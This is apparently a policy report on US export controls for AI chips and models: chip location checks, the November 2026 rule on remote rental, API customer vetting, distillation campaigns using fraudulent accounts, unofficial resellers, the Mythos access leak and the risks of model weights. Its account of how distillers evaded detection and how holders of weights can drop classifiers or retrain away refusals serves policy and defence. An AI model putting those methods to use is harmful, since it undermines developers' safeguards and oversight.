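Targeting works less well once customers learn what attracts attention. GAO's fake company in 2009 bought a sensor without raising any of the published warning signs, and smugglers can read them too. If every guilty site avoided suspicion, visits to suspicious sites would find nothing year after year, and officials might conclude that the approved list was clean. Keeping some visits random reduces this risk. With seven visits to suspicious sites and three random visits to the rest, officials would have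 about a one in three chance of finding at least one of ten guilty sites that had all avoided suspicion. Comparing the results of the two kinds of visit would also help them judge how well the warning signs work.

Honest customers also have reason to object to targeted inspections, because officials may repeatedly inspect companies from certain countries simply because those are the cases they know about. Random inspections spread the burden more evenly, and no company needs to take one as an accusation.

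### Asking the chip where it is

A chip that could report its own location would make many visits to check where chips are unnecessary. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence, a technology he said would help detect and prevent smuggling. In his statement, he gave no figures for how many chips it covers or how many smuggled ones it has found.

Timing a chip's reply to a trusted computer, as BIS suggested for data centres in 2025, shows the maximum distance between them. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means a round trip of at most 2,000 kilometres and a chip no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip that answers a computer in Singapore this quickly can't be in China. For chips in northern Thailand, the same 1,000 kilometres would reach into China, so the trusted computer would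 have to be closer to the chips and the time limit shorter. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because a busy network can delay a signal from a nearby chip.

The check works only if the chip is switched on and connected. A server won't reply if a smuggler leaves it in a box or keeps it off the internet, but some secure data centres also keep their machines offline for good reasons. Suppose that 1 percent of 100,000 approved servers are in the wrong country and never reply, and that 3 percent of the others don't reply for innocent reasons. Officials would have 1,000 smuggled servers and 2,970 innocent ones to investigate. That is too many false alarms for automatic punishment, but silence would still be a useful guide for inspectors. About one in four of the silent servers would be smuggled, compared with one in a hundred if inspectors chose from all approved servers at random.

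Customers may also worry that the maker or the US government could use such a system to learn more than the chips' location, or one day to switch the chips off. A foreign government that wants control over its own computing has reason to take this seriously, and might buy from a supplier that doesn't track its chips. Customers would worry less if the system reported only an approximate location and outsiders could examine the software.

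## Customer checks for rented computing power

A data centre can keep all the chips it has permission to buy and still rent their computing power to a company that the government would have refused. Customers send programs and data to the chips over the internet and get the results back the same way. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced Nvidia processor could rent time on one instead.

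A list of approved chip buyers determines who may own the chips, but the owners decide who can use them. Until November 2026, the US government had little say in those decisions.

### Whether renting is an export

Export rules mostly cover things that cross a border, and a rented chip stays where it is. In January 2009, BIS advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS similarly did not treat a foreigner's use of a program on an American server as an export, as long as the user couldn't download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

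Relying on the ability to end a rental later is sensible for accounting software but works badly for AI. A company that rents chips to train a model can download the model and keep it after the rental ends.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give BIS explicit power over remote access. It was not yet law in early December 2026, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) listed it among the legislation still to come. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic treated foreigners' use of a model through an API as something the department could already control. In November, BIS took a more careful approach with a new rule that attaches the licence requirement to the chips. A supplier needs a licence to send chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre will provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Sending a chip abroad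 is plainly an export, so BIS did not have to argue that renting one is. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) nevertheless describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule narrows the old position without entirely overturning it.

This approach gives BIS no control over chips that never leave the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in America and use them from abroad. A company in Shanghai could need a supplier with a licence to use a large cluster near Oslo, but not to use one in Texas. American officials can at least inspect the Texas data centre or demand its records in court, but unless they do, the company would end up with the same trained model.

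### What Chinese companies could lawfully rent

There is little public evidence about these rentals, and most of it comes from unnamed sources. Reuters reported on 12 November 2026 that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure Nvidia-powered computing capacity abroad before Washington tightened its rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026), the story relied on three unnamed people. They said that one major Chinese cloud provider had discussed securing overseas capacity, that other companies had asked data centres about reservations, and that smaller AI labs were considering the same in Southeast Asia.

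Nvidia's behaviour is better evidence that the practice was common. Shortly before the rule, Nvidia reportedly told its cloud partners that at least 51 percent of their business had to come from outside China (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). It would have had little reason to set such a quota if hardly any partner had large Chinese customers.

Most of this was probably legal, because renting time on chips did not require the licence needed to supply them. The licence requirement for supplying advanced chips to companies with a Chinese parent dates from 17 November 2023, but many in the industry were unsure whether it still applied after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026). On 31 May, BIS (2026) issued guidance confirming that it did. So a Chinese company's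 Singapore subsidiary needed a licensed supplier to buy chips, but it could rent the same chips from a Singaporean data centre unless some other prohibition applied, such as one on military use.

The licence requirement is hard to apply when a data centre buys chips because one Chinese customer has agreed to rent all of them. The requirement covers chips that are "for" a company with a Chinese parent, and an official could argue that these were for the tenant from the start. The data centre would reply that it owns the chips, runs them and can rent them to someone else when the contract ends. BIS's November notice makes claims, which Morrison Foerster's lawyers call "significant but contestable", about the legal status of earlier data centres with Chinese tenants. Some operators may therefore have to defend rentals that they had good reason to think were allowed.

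The distinction between renting out chips and exporting them also matters for companies under investigation, such as Megaspeed. Before November 2026, a cloud company that kept chips in its own racks and rented them to Chinese users might have acted legally, but sending the chips to China without a licence was illegal. The Chinese users could have got the same computing power either way.

### The November rule, step by step

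BIS (2026) said that the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. It also said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the text. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before.

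A data centre near Oslo might order 2,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. Norway is not one of the five countries for which BIS introduced a new chip licence, so the destination causes no difficulty. But the seller needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to a company with its head office in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. BIS will consider the application case by case. The same applies if the customer is in Dublin but its ultimate parent is in Shanghai. Under US export rules, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by ignoring news reports about the data centre's new Chinese tenant.

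"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), BIS's rating for chips. The limit also applies across linked data centres, which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data, so an operator can't stay under it by splitting a customer's computing between two such sites. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

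US export controls still apply even if a Taiwanese company has built the chips into its own servers. Many US export rules exempt foreign products that contain only a small proportion of American parts, but BIS does not allow that exemption for these servers.

Suppose the Oslo data centre has no Chinese customers when it buys the chips, but takes one on two years later. BIS treats the change in use as a transfer, for which the owner or operator needs a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. Without this provision, a data centre could avoid the licence requirement by waiting until its chips arrived before signing a Chinese customer. An operator might argue that accepting a new customer is not a transfer, since the chips stay in the same rack and BIS spent years telling cloud companies that renting out computing power was outside its rules.

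Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence. AIAIAI.FYI calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027. BIS says those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to an operator that needs next year's chips, but less so to one that already has all the chips it wants.

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as software that recommends products in an online shop or videos on a social network. BIS does not consider these a comparable security threat. But a company that recommends videos may also train language models, and it can do both on the same chips. A data centre can more easily check what business a tenant is in than what the tenant runs on the chips. Unless the operator can test a tenant's claim that all its rented chips are for recommendations, the exemption will depend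 on the tenant's word.

### From TPP to chips

A chip's TPP is its maximum speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. If the chip can work with numbers of different lengths, the highest result counts. Using rounded speeds from Nvidia's specifications, the threshold works out like this:

| Chip | Speed × bits | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
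|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 989 × 16 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| B200 (2024) | 9,000 × 4 | about 36,000 | about 333 |
| B300 (2025) | 15,000 × 4 | about 60,000 | about 200 |

At 60,000 TPP per B300, a limit of 12,000,000 TPP allows 200 chips, or 25 servers with eight chips each. At the server prices assumed for the Super Micro case, those would cost roughly $7.5 million to $12.5 million. The limit is low compared with earlier proposals. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let an approved national operator have 633 million TPP in one country in early 2025, more than 50 times as much, though that limit covered all the operator's chips, not only those serving Chinese companies.

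Still, a customer below the limit could do serious work. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A customer renting 760 of these chips could repeat that run in about 3,700 hours, or five months. That estimate doesn't include the experiments DeepSeek did first, and a model from 2024 is no longer close to the frontier.

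TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how much computing a customer does with them. A customer who rents 1,000 B300s for a weekend uses 48,000 chip-hours and reaches five times the threshold, while one who rents 190 for a year uses about 1.7 million and stays below it. If BIS is mainly worried about total computation, it would be better to count chip-hours as well. A limit on speed is easier to enforce in advance, though, because an operator knows how many chips a contract provides but may not know how long the customer will keep renewing it.

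The number also doesn't change as chips improve. At the B300's rating, three full 72-chip racks are enough to exceed it, and with faster chips one rack may eventually be enough. BIS would then be regulating much smaller customers without having changed the rule.

### One tenant, several providers

Suppose a company in Shanghai rents 190 B300s from each of five unrelated, competing providers in different countries. Each provider supplies 11.4 million TPP, just below the threshold, so apparently none of them needs a licence. The company has 950 chips and 57 million TPP in total, nearly five times the threshold. The providers' data centres would not normally count as linked. The company might connect the sites with its own software, but the providers would have no reason to know.

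Five small rentals are a poor substitute for one big cluster when the company wants to train a large model, because the chips constantly exchange results and slow connections between distant sites leave them waiting. Small rentals work much better for running a finished model, because each site can answer its own share of users' questions. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the research firm SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese labs may move towards training models in China and running them abroad. BIS wants to limit the computing power available for "training or running" advanced models, but a limit that applies to each data centre separately will be better at preventing training than running.

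Only someone who could see all five contracts would notice the pattern. The providers are unlikely to tell each other who their customers are, so BIS would have to collect that information, including for rentals below the threshold. BIS might have spotted the Shanghai company from the regular customer lists planned under the AI Diffusion Rule if the company had used the same name each time.

The opposite case is a single data centre with five unrelated Chinese customers, each renting 100 B300s. Each gets 6 million TPP, for a total of 30 million. BIS's summary of the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" with a Chinese head office or parent, while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies". The data centre needs a licence only if BIS counts the customers together. Doing so would also catch a company that split its order among subsidiaries or fronts. The law firm lists the threshold and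 the way BIS adds up computing power as key issues for public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

### A reseller in the middle

Many cloud customers have no contract with the owner of the chips. Suppose the Oslo data centre rents 1,000 B300s to a Singaporean-owned cloud company in Singapore, which rents all of them to the company in Shanghai. BIS's rule covers "direct or indirect access", so adding a reseller does not by itself take the deal outside the rule.

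Only the reseller knows who the customer is, but the data centre has the chips. BIS requires the owner, the operator or any "other party making the transfer" to get a licence for a later change in use. A reseller that has never held a chip may not count as transferring it. If it doesn't, and the data centre did its checks honestly, the Shanghai company could get 60 million TPP without the reseller or the data centre clearly breaking this part of the rule. A reseller that lied about its customers might have broken other parts.

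BIS expects data centres to carry out "robust due diligence", which for a reseller should extend beyond its shareholders to its clients. The data centre could require the names and parent companies of the final users, forbid the reseller to rent to anyone else without permission, and reserve the right to cut off access. It can also monitor how the chips are used without reading anyone's data. If a reseller says it has hundreds of small clients but one job runs on all 1,000 chips for six weeks, the data centre should ask who the client is. The client may be legitimate, such as a European laboratory with a big project.

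In January 2024, BIS proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. BIS had not finalized the proposal when President Biden left office a year later, and President Trump then revoked one of the two executive orders behind it. The proposal would not have covered the Norwegian data centre, because it applied only to American providers and their resellers. It also relied on identity checks, which a front company can pass.

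### Checks by a buyer in China

In January 2026, BIS used customer checks in almost the opposite situation, where the chips would go to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a policy of denying applications to export certain chips there with case-by-case review, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

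One condition required the recipient to use "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) checks to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. KYC checks are meant to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants. The main concern was customers on US denial lists or with ties to foreign militaries. BIS also capped total shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume going to customers in the United States, according to the text in the Federal Register.

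A Chinese cloud company with a licence can therefore have the chips in its own building but must check its customers on the US government's behalf. It has less reason to do this well than the Oslo data centre, because American officials can't easily visit it and it may face pressure at home to serve the military customers that BIS wants it to refuse. The volume cap doesn't depend on the recipient's honesty, so it limits the damage if the checks fail, though a cap of half of American sales could still allow a very large number of chips.

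The two sets of rules also define unacceptable users differently. In January, BIS focused on particular users, such as those on denial lists. In November, it required suppliers to get a licence for any large customer with a Chinese head office or parent, with an exception for recommender systems. BIS probably chose this test because a head office is much easier to check than a military connection.

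### Industry's objections

Cloud companies had already complained about Nvidia's 51 percent quota. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the reaction among foreign providers: "It will definitely hurt business." But the quota was loose as a security measure. If revenue is proportional to the number of chips rented, a provider with 10,000 B300s could have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, almost 25 times BIS's threshold.

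Within a week of the rule taking effect, some suppliers told smaller cloud companies that they would not supply them with chips if *any* of the capacity went to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report relayed in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). This condition is much stricter than either the quota or BIS's own requirements. A Chinese carmaker's design office in Stuttgart that rents 20 chips is far below the threshold, but its provider may now drop it to keep a supplier. The suppliers' caution is understandable, because they would otherwise have to investigate every tenant to be sure that the total stayed within the limit, and as long as chips are scarce they can sell to someone else. But asking BIS for a licence won't help the design office, because BIS never required one.

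The rule's wider costs are already large. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, AIAIAI.FYI reports. Some data centres that rented to Chinese companies now reportedly want to get rid of their Nvidia chips, and banks have paused lending for similar projects, according to Nanos and colleagues. BIS could reply that much of this is what the rule was for. The total doesn't separate business lost because a Chinese military contractor can no longer rent a cluster, which BIS would consider a success, from business lost because a bank is nervous about any link to China. China's commerce ministry has also threatened countermeasures (EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026)), which could add costs for companies that don't rent out chips.

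BIS mainly argues that the rule is a "logical extension" of the existing controls, because refusing to sell chips to a company makes little sense if it can rent the same chips remotely. But the operator of rented chips can see roughly how much a tenant uses and cut it off within minutes, whereas nobody can remotely switch off an ordinary chip that has reached Shanghai. If Chinese companies can't rent American chips, some will smuggle them or buy Chinese ones, and the United States will lose that control. This is a good argument for letting Chinese companies rent chips to run models, because their access ends with the contract. It is weaker for training, because the operator would have to recognise a dangerous project before it finished, and most tenants would reasonably object to the close monitoring this requires.

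## Approved accounts for models used through an API

The operator of rented chips can see how much computing a tenant uses, but usually not what it is for. A company that sells access to a model through an API can also examine the questions and answers, which should make a list of approved customers easier to enforce than it is for machine tools. But the company deals with accounts, so it may not know which people are responsible for misuse.

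Suppose the government has approved a hospital to use a model that finds flaws in software. The hospital opens an account and gets a secret key that lets its programs send requests. An engineer uses the key, or starts an AI agent that sends hundreds of requests without further instructions. The results may then go to an outside firm that the hospital pays to repair its network. Officials have judged only the hospital, and it would still deserve its approval if a thief stole the key, the engineer ran requests for a friend, or the repair firm kept a copy of the results.

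### What a provider can do

An API provider delivers each answer separately and can refuse the next one. It can also limit how much a customer uses, block some kinds of request, and close an account immediately. By contrast, a lathe can make missile parts as well as car parts, and its manufacturer can't see how it is used after delivery.

Anthropic does several of these things with Fable 5. Classifiers check requests during a conversation. If they block one, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days so its staff can look for jailbreaks that the classifiers missed.

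Closing an account doesn't take back earlier answers. A customer who has already used a model to find a flaw in a power company's software still knows about the flaw.

Another limit emerged in the shutdown of June 2026, when Anthropic could not quickly block only foreigners. An internet address suggests where a user is but doesn't show citizenship, so a French engineer in Chicago looks like anyone else there. Business accounts are harder still, because thousands of employees may use a program that sends all its requests with one key, and only the employer knows who they are. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, therefore advised customers as well as developers to consider internal controls on users' nationality.

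Gizmodo reported that Anthropic's new privacy policy that month let it ask for government identification "in certain circumstances". Even this would not always have shown whether a customer was a foreigner, because the company accepted driver's licences, which American states also issue to foreigners.

A provider can act quickly on what it has recorded about an account, such as its name, payment card or past requests. It usually has no record of the user's nationality or of the client the user is working for.

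### Copying a model through its answers

The best-documented misuse of API accounts is distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A rival that collects enough answers can do it too, without getting the original model's weights.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of doing this to Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, what other firms had seen on their own platforms. Some of DeepSeek's accounts shared payment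 methods and sent synchronized requests. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw the company redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

A larger campaign followed. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to 蕃新聞's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Each account averaged about 1,150 exchanges over 45 days, or 26 a day, which a programmer who uses Claude at work could easily send. Any limit per account low enough to stop the campaign would also have stopped many ordinary customers.

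The questions can look ordinary too. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. No provider would ban an account for that prompt alone, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations. The provider therefore has to compare accounts with each other.

OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in a February memo to a House of Representatives committee. It said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting round its defences, according to a Bloomberg report in Taipei Times (2026). Just Security reports that OpenAI attributed the methods to DeepSeek employees.

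In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory and called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development. Some details in the advisory need checking. For example, it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025.

Most of the numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and uses the findings to argue for export controls on chips. But only Anthropic has the logs, so there is no better source. The numbers cover only the accounts it detected, so the rise from 16 million exchanges to 28.8 million could mean more copying, better detection or both, and both figures may miss careful distillers. The counts also don't measure how much the copied answers improved anybody's model. EconoTimes'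 *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much China's AI sector as a whole depends on distillation.

### Anthropic's new defences

On 12 October, Anthropic announced that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers collected by around 90 to 99 percent, though it described the evidence as early (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026).

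Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer "reasoning tokens", the short pieces of text that make up the working a model writes out before it answers. Distillers can still collect the answers, and they can learn a lot from less than the full reasoning. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese report on the announcement, Anthropic's own test found that a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4 percent on a set of programming problems, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8. Hiding the full reasoning makes copying less effective, but a rival would probably still want the model trained on summaries.

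Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. It sets stricter limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. Since 24 September, it has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block, so distillers now pay for these failed attempts.

These measures sometimes affect honest customers too. 许 gives the classifier's false-alarm rate as under 0.1 percent. Suppose the rate is 0.1 percent, one request in 10,000 is an attempt to extract reasoning, and the classifier catches every attempt. In every million requests, it would block 100 real attempts and about 1,000 innocent requests. That is tolerable if the penalty is one refused answer, but a single blocked request would be a poor reason to close someone's account.

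Distillers are also paying customers. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of their traffic. A provider with weaker finances might look for distillers less carefully, and they can move to whichever company has the weakest defences.

### Unofficial resellers

The fraudulent accounts often belong to middlemen. A reseller opens or buys many accounts, forwards its customers' requests through them and passes back the answers, so the provider can't see who the customers are. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

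Copying is only part of this trade. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes a market that serves students, professors, hobbyists and tech workers, often at 70 to 90 percent below official prices. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. According to Qian, people in the trade responded with forged documents and by using real people, some recruited in poor countries, to pass the check. The check correctly matches these people's faces to their documents, but it doesn't identify who will use the account.

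Qian relied on informal conversations and desk research, which support the findings on prices and methods better than any conclusions about the market's size. Willison (2026) summarises a separate investigation by Matt Lenhard that found much the same business, financed partly by free trials and stolen credit cards. Lenhard's main source was a thread on a Chinese forum.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 academic papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17. The researchers audited three of the services by sending the same questions to them and to the official APIs. They also ran tests designed to recognise a model from its style of answering, and 11 of the 24 model connections they tested failed. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash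 scored about 84 percent through the official API but about 37 percent through each of the three resellers.

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. At least one model behaved differently from the official version at seven of the ten cheap resellers and at two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With such small groups, the difference could be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, 7 of the 35 combinations of reseller and model had gained or lost a warning. Five resellers reported thousands more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests.

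Neither study can establish which model answered, since a reseller might have changed the instructions or settings rather than the model. Wu and colleagues also tested only services with an English interface that accepted cards or PayPal, which leaves out much of the Chinese market that Qian describes. Still, a barred customer who pays a reseller for the best American model may well be getting a cheaper one. Fraud by resellers therefore provides a little unplanned protection, although a serious laboratory would soon notice the difference on hard problems.

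A reseller that provides the real model can record every question and answer. Chinese developers told Qian that some resellers make their profit by selling these records, which buyers could use to train other models. Nobody has verified how common this is. If it is common, a distiller can buy the records and doesn't need any accounts of its own.

### The Mythos incident

Bloomberg reported that members of a private online forum got access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it in April 2026, when it was reserved for Glasswing partners (as summarised by SiliconANGLE, 2026). By the time of the report two weeks later, they had used the model regularly, reportedly not for cybersecurity, and had given Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

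One member of the group that leaked Anthropic's model Mythos worked for a contractor to Anthropic. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, reports that the group combined that person's access with information from an earlier leak at another company to guess where the model was. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had no evidence that the access had spread beyond those systems.

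The weak point was one of Anthropic's own suppliers, so better vetting of approved customers such as Apple or JPMorganChase would not have prevented this. A government that approves customers for a model should therefore ask who else has access to it, including the provider's contractors.

Monitoring did not end the access quickly either. The group still had it when Bloomberg published its story, so Anthropic either hadn't noticed or hadn't yet shut it down. If the members really avoided cybersecurity work, monitoring for attacks would have had little to detect. Checking that the user belonged to an approved organisation might have been more useful, unless the contractor's login counted as valid.

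David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access. A rough calculation supports him. If 3,000 people can use a model and each has a one in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance of a year without a leak is 0.999^3000, or about 5 percent. Lindner also said that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. That is a guess about a much more capable group, and the incident provides no evidence for it.

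### How companies choose customers

Most of the original Project Glasswing partners that Anthropic named were too large to be mistaken for front companies. Anthropic's verification programmes for Mythos 5.2 are also open to smaller security firms, which may need the model just as much but are much harder to vet. Anthropic wrote in February that people behind fraudulent accounts most often exploited its programmes for education, start-ups and security research, and it has tightened verification in all of them. A security research start-up could belong to two of these groups, and it is the sort of company that would ask for Mythos.

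Anthropic uses a version of the 50 percent ownership test. Since September 2025, it has refused any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported places such as China. BIS's suspended Affiliates Rule starts at exactly half. A joint venture split equally between an American and a Chinese company would therefore pass Anthropic's test but fail BIS's if the Chinese owner were on the Entity List.

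OpenAI is more permissive. It prohibits direct use from China but told reporters that some companies with Chinese backing may use its models from permitted countries. OpenAI and Google confirmed in July that they supplied Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 蕃新聞. The sales were legal, although the Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having links to the Chinese military. Alibaba is contesting its listing.

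An Alibaba subsidiary could be a customer of OpenAI under its own name while Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba of using 25,000 false names. Because OpenAI knows who the subsidiary is, it can set a limit for the whole company and see if its requests start to resemble distillation. But OpenAI is also selling the subsidiary answers it could use for distillation, and a company with an account in its own name can still open others under false names.

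A rule about ownership also has to work after a customer is sold. A passport and a selfie identify the person who opened the account, but they don't show whether a Chinese group has since bought that person's employer. Anthropic's rule would forbid access after such a sale, but someone would have to notice the sale to enforce it. Because customers need continued access, an API provider could easily require an administrator to confirm the company's owners every few months, and suspend access to its strongest models if no answer came. This would catch honest companies that had forgotten to report a sale, but to catch dishonest ones the provider would have to compare their answers with company registers, as officials do.

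### Passports or logs

Identity checks and monitoring fail in different circumstances. A provider that knows a customer's identity can hold somebody responsible for misuse and can stop a banned customer from returning under the same name, but identity checks are of little use once accounts are for sale. Monitoring still works on an account with a false name, but only if the misuse looks unusual.

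The right mix depends on the number of customers. With 100 approved organisations, a provider can ask each to name the people who will use the model, call the security chief if something looks odd, and know roughly how each one normally uses the model. With hundreds of millions of users, it can't do any of this by hand. Asking everyone for a passport would create a huge store of sensitive documents and raise the price of borrowed identities. Qian warns that the faces and documents people sell to pass such checks can later be used in bank fraud.

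Monitoring intrudes on customers' work. An approved bank that uses Mythos to examine its own software sends the provider its code and gets back a list of unrepaired flaws. Thirty days of such records from 100 banks and utilities would be very valuable to a hacker. Anthropic acknowledged in June that keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days had real drawbacks with customers. Hospitals and law firms may have duties of confidentiality that make monitoring even harder to accept.

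A provider could keep the text of requests for a short time and keep less revealing data, such as payment details and the times and volumes of requests, for longer. Much of the evidence that Anthropic cited in February was this less revealing data. To investigate a new jailbreak, however, staff also need to read what the user wrote.

The three US agencies recommend that AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers share what they know, because distillers spread their accounts among them. This would help detect campaigns that look small to each company, but a customer wrongly suspected by one provider might lose access to several. The agencies' advice to "subtly alter" answers to suspected distillers is more troubling. A distiller might train on the bad data without knowing it, but a wrongly flagged hospital might also receive altered answers, leading its engineers to believe that their network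 had no further security holes. For models used to protect important systems, an open refusal is much safer because an honest customer can complain.

### A contractor with two clients

An approved American bank hires a security firm in Warsaw to look for flaws in its payment software, and the firm's engineer gets a login under the bank's account. The firm also works for a company that the government would never have approved, and the engineer uses the bank's login to examine that company's code.

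The list doesn't help because the bank is on it. Press accounts of the government's annex mention approved organisations' employees but not their contractors, so it's unclear whether the engineer should have had access. A passport check would confirm only that the engineer is who the bank says. Monitoring is more likely to catch this, since the code might be in a different programming language or contain another company's name. But security firms routinely examine unfamiliar code, and the provider has no list of the bank's software.

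A bank with an approved account could let contractors use the model only inside a system that contains the bank's own code, give each contractor a separate login that expires with the contract, and compare the logs with the work it ordered. If an engineer starts an AI agent, the agent's requests should carry the engineer's name. Otherwise, an investigator could trace them only to the bank. The provider could make these arrangements a condition of access for contractors, and could then close one login without cutting off the whole bank.

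In a harder version, the engineer never touches the barred client's code. The bank and the barred client use the same open-source program, and the bank has asked for it to be searched for flaws. The model finds a serious one, and the engineer tells the barred client before anyone has repaired it. Neither the provider nor the bank could find the breach in the logs, because the bank wanted every request, the right person made each one on the right system, and the breach happened in a conversation afterwards. Closing the account is too late once the engineer has read about the flaw, but the bank could have asked about the firm's other clients before hiring it, and it could give contractors only the results they need.

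## Copies of model weights held by approved customers

Closing an API account stops the customer from using the model, but a customer with its own copy of the weights can keep using the model for as long as it has the computers to run it on.

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, make up a two-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive and takes less than half an hour to send over a 10-gigabit connection. Making another copy costs next to nothing. Running the model costs more, but one or two servers, each with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, have enough memory. They would cost $300,000 to $1 million at the prices assumed for the Super Micro case. A thief couldn't serve millions of users with so little hardware, but it would be enough for a team of hackers.

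The developer's safeguards give little protection once someone else has a copy of the weights. Classifiers are separate programs, so whoever holds the weights can choose not to run them. Developers also train the model to refuse some requests, but the holder can train it further until it stops refusing. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the AI Diffusion Rule, gives the ease of removing safeguards as one reason to control weights.

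Theft is also harder to notice. An inventory will reveal a stolen machine tool or missing uranium, but not a copied model, because the thief leaves the original in place. The developer might learn of the theft only when someone starts using the copy, and perhaps not even then, because the thief can sell the model's answers under another name.

Nobody can recall a customer's copy of the weights. The US Bureau of Industry and Security warned that a terrorist organisation with the weights of an advanced model could gain "permanent access" to everything the model can do, and that after one leak it would be difficult to stop the weights from spreading worldwide.

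### The US control on weights

BIS has tried only once to require licenses for model weights themselves. In the Diffusion Rule, it added entry 4E091 to its control list to cover the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Training a model at that threshold takes about 70 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed, or 30,000 chips for a little over three months. That is roughly 25 times the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for its V3 model.

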